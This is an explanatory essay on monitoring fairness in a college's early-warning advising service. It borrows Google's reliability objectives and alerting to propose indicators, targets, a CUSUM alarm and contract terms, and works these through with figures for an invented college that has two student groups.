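Averages can hide problems too. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take 20 times as long. The invented college with two groups helped 30% of its students in need overall, but 36% in group A and 24% in group B. Google's solution is to set separate objectives for different classes of user. In its example, paying customers have a higher reliability target than free ones, whereas a college would measure each group separately against the same target.

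### What is already on sale

Some vendors already sell fairness indicators for models. DataRobot, the platform on which Centennial College built its early-warning models, lets customers choose a fairness measure for a model in use and set up notifications (DataRobot, *Set up fairness monitoring*). It can also report fairness scores over time, by default for the previous seven days (DataRobot, *Bias and fairness*). A Databricks product compares a model's logged predictions between groups, using measures that include statistical parity and equal opportunity (Databricks, *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models*). An Amazon tool recalculates bias measures on live data and sends an alert when a confidence interval falls outside an allowed range (Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*).

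A college could set a target for any of these measures. But the hypothetical college would meet it, because its model treats the two groups identically and the software doesn't count the advisers' phone calls.

*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) comes closer to measuring the service. It proposes adding a "subgroup equity monitor" to colleges' dashboards to estimate whether an intervention rule would widen or narrow the gaps in retention between student groups. So far the framework only simulates hypothetical help and doesn't count the help students received.

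It is unclear whether any school or regulator regularly measures the help each group receives against a target. No such measure appears in the published accounts of the services described earlier, though a college could keep one internally.

### Five counts for an early-warning service

Google recommends five or fewer types of indicator because people stop paying attention to a long list. The set below is one option for an early-warning service. The college calculates every indicator separately for group A and group B.

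| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Students with a current score and working contact details | All enrolled students | Third week of each term | Registrar |
| Students missed | Students in need whom the model did not flag | All students in need | Each term | Vendor, at a threshold fixed in the contract |
| Help received | Students in need who spoke to an adviser by the eighth week | All students in need | Each term | Head of advising |
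| Benefit | Students in need who got back on track because of the help | All students in need | Each year, averaged over three years | Head of the college |
| Time to correct an error | Reports of a wrong record, flag or decision that staff settled within 15 working days | All reports made at least 15 working days ago | Each term | Complaints officer |

Access comes first because the other counts can leave out students who have no usable score. The Dutch risk score looked fair in 2019 partly because many students born outside Europe had no usable score.

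The last indicator counts old reports whether or not staff have settled them. If it used only settled reports, a complaint that lasted seven months, like Robin Pocornie's at VU Amsterdam, would not affect the result until it ended. The college should also publish how many reports each group makes. A group that makes few reports may experience few errors, or its members may not know how to report them.

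A real college would have to choose which groups to compare. It could start with those that equality law protects and add others that its staff and students think are disadvantaged, such as students with jobs. It should settle the list before it sees any results, so that nobody can pick groups that make the service look fair.

In the invented college, three of the indicators can be calculated from the figures already given:

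| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed | 20% | 20% | 0 | −8 to 8 |
| Help received | 72% | 48% | 24 | 15 to 33 |
| Benefit | 36% | 24% | 12 | 3 to 21 |

With 200 students in need in each group, the college can be fairly confident that group B benefits less, but the true gap could be from 3 to 21 points. These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the college knows exactly who needed help and who benefited from it, which is rarely true.

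The problem is easier to see in help received than in benefit. The gap in help received is twice as large, because help works for only half of the students advisers reach. The college can also measure help received within weeks.

### An objective, an alarm and a remedy

The college could set a two-part objective: advisers will reach at least 60% of the students in need in every group, and the gap between groups will be at most 10 points. The first part gives each group an error budget of 80 students. Advisers did not reach 56 students in need in group A, which is within the budget, and 104 in group B, which is 24 over it.

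The objective needs both the 10-point limit on the gap and the 60% floor. With the limit alone, advisers could meet the objective by reaching either 42 more flagged students in group B or 42 fewer in group A. Reaching fewer in group A would leave help received at 58% in group A and 48% in group B, which the floor rules out. With the floor alone, help received could be 72% in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 12 points.

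For an alarm, the college needs a number that it can check every week. It won't know every student in need by then, but it will know whom the model has flagged and whom the advisers have reached. Narla describes a rule, known as CUSUM, that adds up small excesses over time. Adapted to the gap in contact rates, measured in percentage points, the standard version is

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + gap<sub>*t*</sub> − 11)

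Here *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the running total in week *t*, starting from zero, and the 11 is the 10-point limit plus a point of slack. The alarm goes off when the total passes 10. A 30-point gap, like the one between the 90% and 60% contact rates in the example, would trigger it in the first week. Gaps of 14, 15, 13 and 16 points would add 3, 4, 2 and 5 to the total and trigger it in the fourth week, although none of those gaps looks alarming alone.

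Narla tested the rule only on simulated changes in models' predictions, so a college would have to try it on its own past records to see how often it gives false alarms. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A college that compares four pairs of groups on five indicators makes 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level it should expect about one false alarm per check. Some of the methods in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) give error bounds that hold at every point in time at once, which suits a college that checks repeatedly. They don't require access to the model, but they assume the system follows a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state.

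After an alarm, the head of advising has to find the cause. Suppose the call log shows that advisers phone during the day, when many students in group B are at work. These daytime calls reach 144 of group B's 240 flagged students. If advisers tried again in the evening and reached 42 more, help received would rise to 62%, assuming that students in need are as easy to reach as the others. With group A still at 72%, the college would meet both parts of its objective.

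If the college can't pay for more calls, it could shift effort so that advisers reach 36 fewer students in group A and 36 more in group B. Help received would then be 60% in both groups. The service would still help 120 students, but 60 in each group instead of 72 in group A and 48 in group B. Group A would lose out, so the college should decide openly whether to accept that loss.

### What to put in the contract

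*Fairness Theatre* recommends that contracts with vendors include fairness thresholds, information about the training data and the choice of inputs, regular audits shared with student representatives, remedies when disparities exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when a college's circumstances change. It doesn't propose specific figures. For the invented college, the terms might be:

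- **Objective:** At the agreed threshold, the model misses no more than 25% of the students in need in either group.
- **Audit:** Each term, an independent auditor calculates the rates and sends them to the college, the vendor and student representatives.
- **Remedy:** If the model misses the objective, the vendor investigates and corrects the fault before the next term. If it misses the objective two terms running, the college gets part of its fee back and may end the contract.
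- **Retraining:** The college can require retraining when its student population changes, as might happen at an Ontario college after Canada capped student visas in 2024.

The remedy is gradual because one bad term may be due to chance. With 200 students in need in each group, a model whose true rate is 20% would exceed 25% in at least one group about one term in fifteen. It would do so two terms in a row less than 1% of the time.

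A vendor would reasonably refuse to guarantee how many students get help, because it doesn't employ the advisers. Google recommends setting objectives for the parts of a system as well as for the whole, each with its own owner. The vendor can therefore be responsible for the share of students in need whom the model flags, and the college for the share of those students whom advisers reach. Multiplying the two gives the share of students in need whom the service reaches. If the vendor guarantees to flag 75%, advisers have to reach 80% of them to meet the 60% floor. If the model flags less than 60% of the students in need in a group, the service can't meet the floor even if advisers reach all of them.

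*Fairness Theatre* gives reasons to doubt that contracts will be enough. Many public bodies can't judge a vendor's claims about fairness, a single college has little bargaining power, and a right to audit may be worthless if the vendor doesn't cooperate. The terms above partly avoid the last problem, because the auditor needs only the scores and the college's own records. Ontario's 24 public colleges could gain bargaining power by negotiating together. Neither arrangement has a track record in the cases described here.

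The contract also doesn't protect students from the college's own failures, because students are not parties to it. If the college misses its objective for group B, a fine could make matters worse by reducing the money for advisers. It might be better for the college to publish a rule in advance that moves advising hours to group B after it misses the objective in two terms. *Fairness Theatre* suggests giving student boards authority over fairness criteria, and such a board could also decide when the rule applies.

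### Inequality that the college did not cause

A college decides when its advisers call and how often they try again. This weakens the objection that measuring help received blames the college for gaps that existed long before its students enrolled. For example, if students in group B have jobs because their families are poor, the college can still call in the evening even though it didn't cause the poverty.

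The objection is much stronger for benefit, because many influences outside the college affect who finishes. One response is to compare the gap between groups before and after the service starts. Liu and colleagues describe a study of Kentucky's courts that did this and found a disparity that a test of the risk score would not have revealed. A 2011 law required judges to give more weight to the score when deciding on release before trial. Before the law, Black and white defendants were released without having to post money at similar rates. Judges then became more lenient overall, but white defendants gained more in the short term. Their gain was 30% larger than Black defendants' among those with low risk scores, and 62% larger among those with moderate scores.

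A before-and-after comparison also captures anything else that changed at the same time. If a college has too few places for everyone it wants to help, it can draw lots among students with similar scores and compare the results. For example, if 200 students compete for 100 places, and 60 of those who get a place finish the year compared with 45 of those who don't, the estimated effect of the help is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. Splitting the students by group would make the estimate less certain, which is why the benefit indicator uses a three-year average.

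### Help hides who needed it

A student who gets help and passes looks the same in the records as one who never needed help, which can badly distort the indicators. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 students in need, all of whom fail unless the service helps them, and the college counts the students who fail as the ones who needed help. If 72 recover in group A and 48 in group B, the college counts 128 students in need in group A and 152 in group B.

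The model missed 40 students in each group. Its recorded miss rate would be 31% (40 of 128) in group A and 26% (40 of 152) in group B, although the true rate is 20% in both. The model would therefore look worse for the group that got more help, and the vendor could face a penalty because the college's advisers did their job well.

The college can avoid this by recording need before advisers start calling. It could count every student who has failed a first test or missed two assignments by the third week. Later help can't remove anyone from that count. However, the count would leave out students who start struggling later. If an early sign identified need perfectly, the college could also drop the model and call the students who showed that sign.

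An early sign may also measure need less accurately in one group than in another. Liu and colleagues give an example from health care, in which an algorithm used patients' costs to represent their medical needs. When tested against costs, the algorithm seemed well calibrated across racial groups. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced more barriers to care, and more direct measures of need revealed a large disparity. Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds across several measures. A college could compare test results with attendance and students' own reports of whether they are struggling.

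These checks won't identify exactly which students would have failed without help. Liu and colleagues define unequal benefit as a difference between groups in how often people who would do better with help receive it. But the college sees each student's outcome either with help or without it, never both. If help never makes anyone worse off, a good comparison group can show how many students would do better with help, but not which ones.

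### Small groups and missing records

If group B had only 20 students in need and the same rates, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap in benefit would run from about −8 to 32 points, so the college couldn't tell which group the service favored, if either. Even if both groups had the same 36% chance of benefit, random variation would produce a measured gap averaging about 9 points in one direction or the other.

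Websites with few visitors have the same problem. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that gets ten requests an hour, where one failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%. With a 99.9% target, that failure uses about 14% of the month's error budget. Google suggests combining related services, measuring over a longer period or generating artificial requests. It also says investigating every failure may make sense when each request is valuable.

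A college could combine three years of records. If the rates stayed the same and there were 200 students in need in group A and 20 in group B each year, the interval would be about 0.5 to 23.5 points, which just excludes zero. But combining the years could hide a sudden failure this term.

Some of Fenu and colleagues' participants wanted an independent body to test services with sample data. That body could send a model the records of invented students from a small group, but this wouldn't test the rest of the service, because advisers won't speak to invented students. Google similarly warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

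For a group this small, the college would probably learn most by looking at every case. About 15 of the 20 students would not have benefited, and someone could read their files and talk to them in a few days. That wouldn't prove the group gets worse treatment, but it could reveal a fixable cause, such as letters in a language the students don't read well.

A college may also lack the group data it needs to measure fairness. A national statistics office can match the records and return only totals, as one did for the Dutch grants. Without such an office, students can state their group voluntarily, and the college should report how many don't answer.

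### Targets that people can game

Liu and colleagues apply Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They cite rankings that may encourage hospitals to avoid high-risk patients, and child welfare workers who changed an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted. An adviser under pressure to raise a contact rate could count a voicemail as a conversation, and a college could shrink its list of students in need by defining need more narrowly.

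A participant in Fenu and colleagues' study worried that people would spend all their time improving one fairness measure, then declare an unfair result fair because the measure looked good. Using more than one indicator makes this harder. For instance, if advisers hurry through their calls, the indicator for help received will rise, but the one for benefit may not. The college can also ask a random sample of students whether they spoke to an adviser, and require outside approval before anyone changes a definition. Targets are still useful even though these checks don't make gaming impossible, because a college without targets can neglect group B without manipulating any measure.

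The floor guards against levelling down, as the example with the advisers' calls shows, but only if it is high enough. A floor of 40% would have allowed the college to leave group B as it was. Google advises against basing a target on current performance without further thought.

Some things that matter to students can't be expressed as a ratio. Liu and colleagues warn that organizations tend to neglect values such as dignity because they are hard to count, and Google acknowledges that "user delight" is hard to turn into an objective. A student could speak to an adviser by the eighth week and still feel humiliated by the conversation. The college therefore also needs to interview students and look for complaints that its indicators don't explain. Google's handbook recommends a similar check, in which engineers compare error counts with the number of support requests. If complaints rise sharply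 while the indicators stay steady, the indicators probably don't measure whatever is causing the complaints.

### Results that arrive too late

The result that matters most, graduation, can take years to measure. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial shows that such a service can work, but a college can't wait six years to respond to a problem with phone calls.

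The college can respond during the term to how much help students receive, and use the slower benefit indicator to check whether that help is worthwhile. It needs both indicators because early measures can mislead. In Tennessee, requiring three right answers in a row raised the number of students who "mastered" a skill but had no detectable effect on their test scores. If, over three years, more students in group B speak to advisers but no more of them finish, the college should change what the advisers offer.

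### Why the model still needs its own tests

A college can't measure the service indicators until students have used the service. If it relied on them alone, it would discover a faulty model only after the model had affected real students for at least a few weeks. Testing the model on past records can catch some faults before launch. The college can then run the model for a term without showing anyone the scores, or start with a small share of students, much as Google suggests releasing a software change to 1% of users first.

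The college has to repeat the model tests whenever the vendor retrains the model or the student population changes. Narla points out that organizations typically audit fairness once, at launch, even though the gap between groups can grow while the model's accuracy holds steady.

Model tests also help locate a fault. The table shows three different ways the service could help 24% of the students in need in group B.

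| | Caught by the model | Reached, of those caught | Help works, of those reached | Helped, of all in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| Group B, if advisers reach fewer students | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Group B, if the model misses more students | 53% | 90% | 50% | 24% |
| Group B, if the help suits them less well | 80% | 90% | 33% | 24% |

The benefit indicator is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, evening calls would help. In the second, they would do little because advisers already reach 90% of the students the model catches, but retraining the model would help. In the third, retraining would not help, and the college needs to find out what kind of support group B's students want.

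Correcting a model that isn't at fault can also do harm. Narla applied a common correction, adjusting the model's thresholds, to data from several fields, including education. It reduced the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where that gap had been more than 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to check the model before changing it. In the invented college, the groups' flag rates are identical, and the correction would leave the advisers' calls just as unequal.
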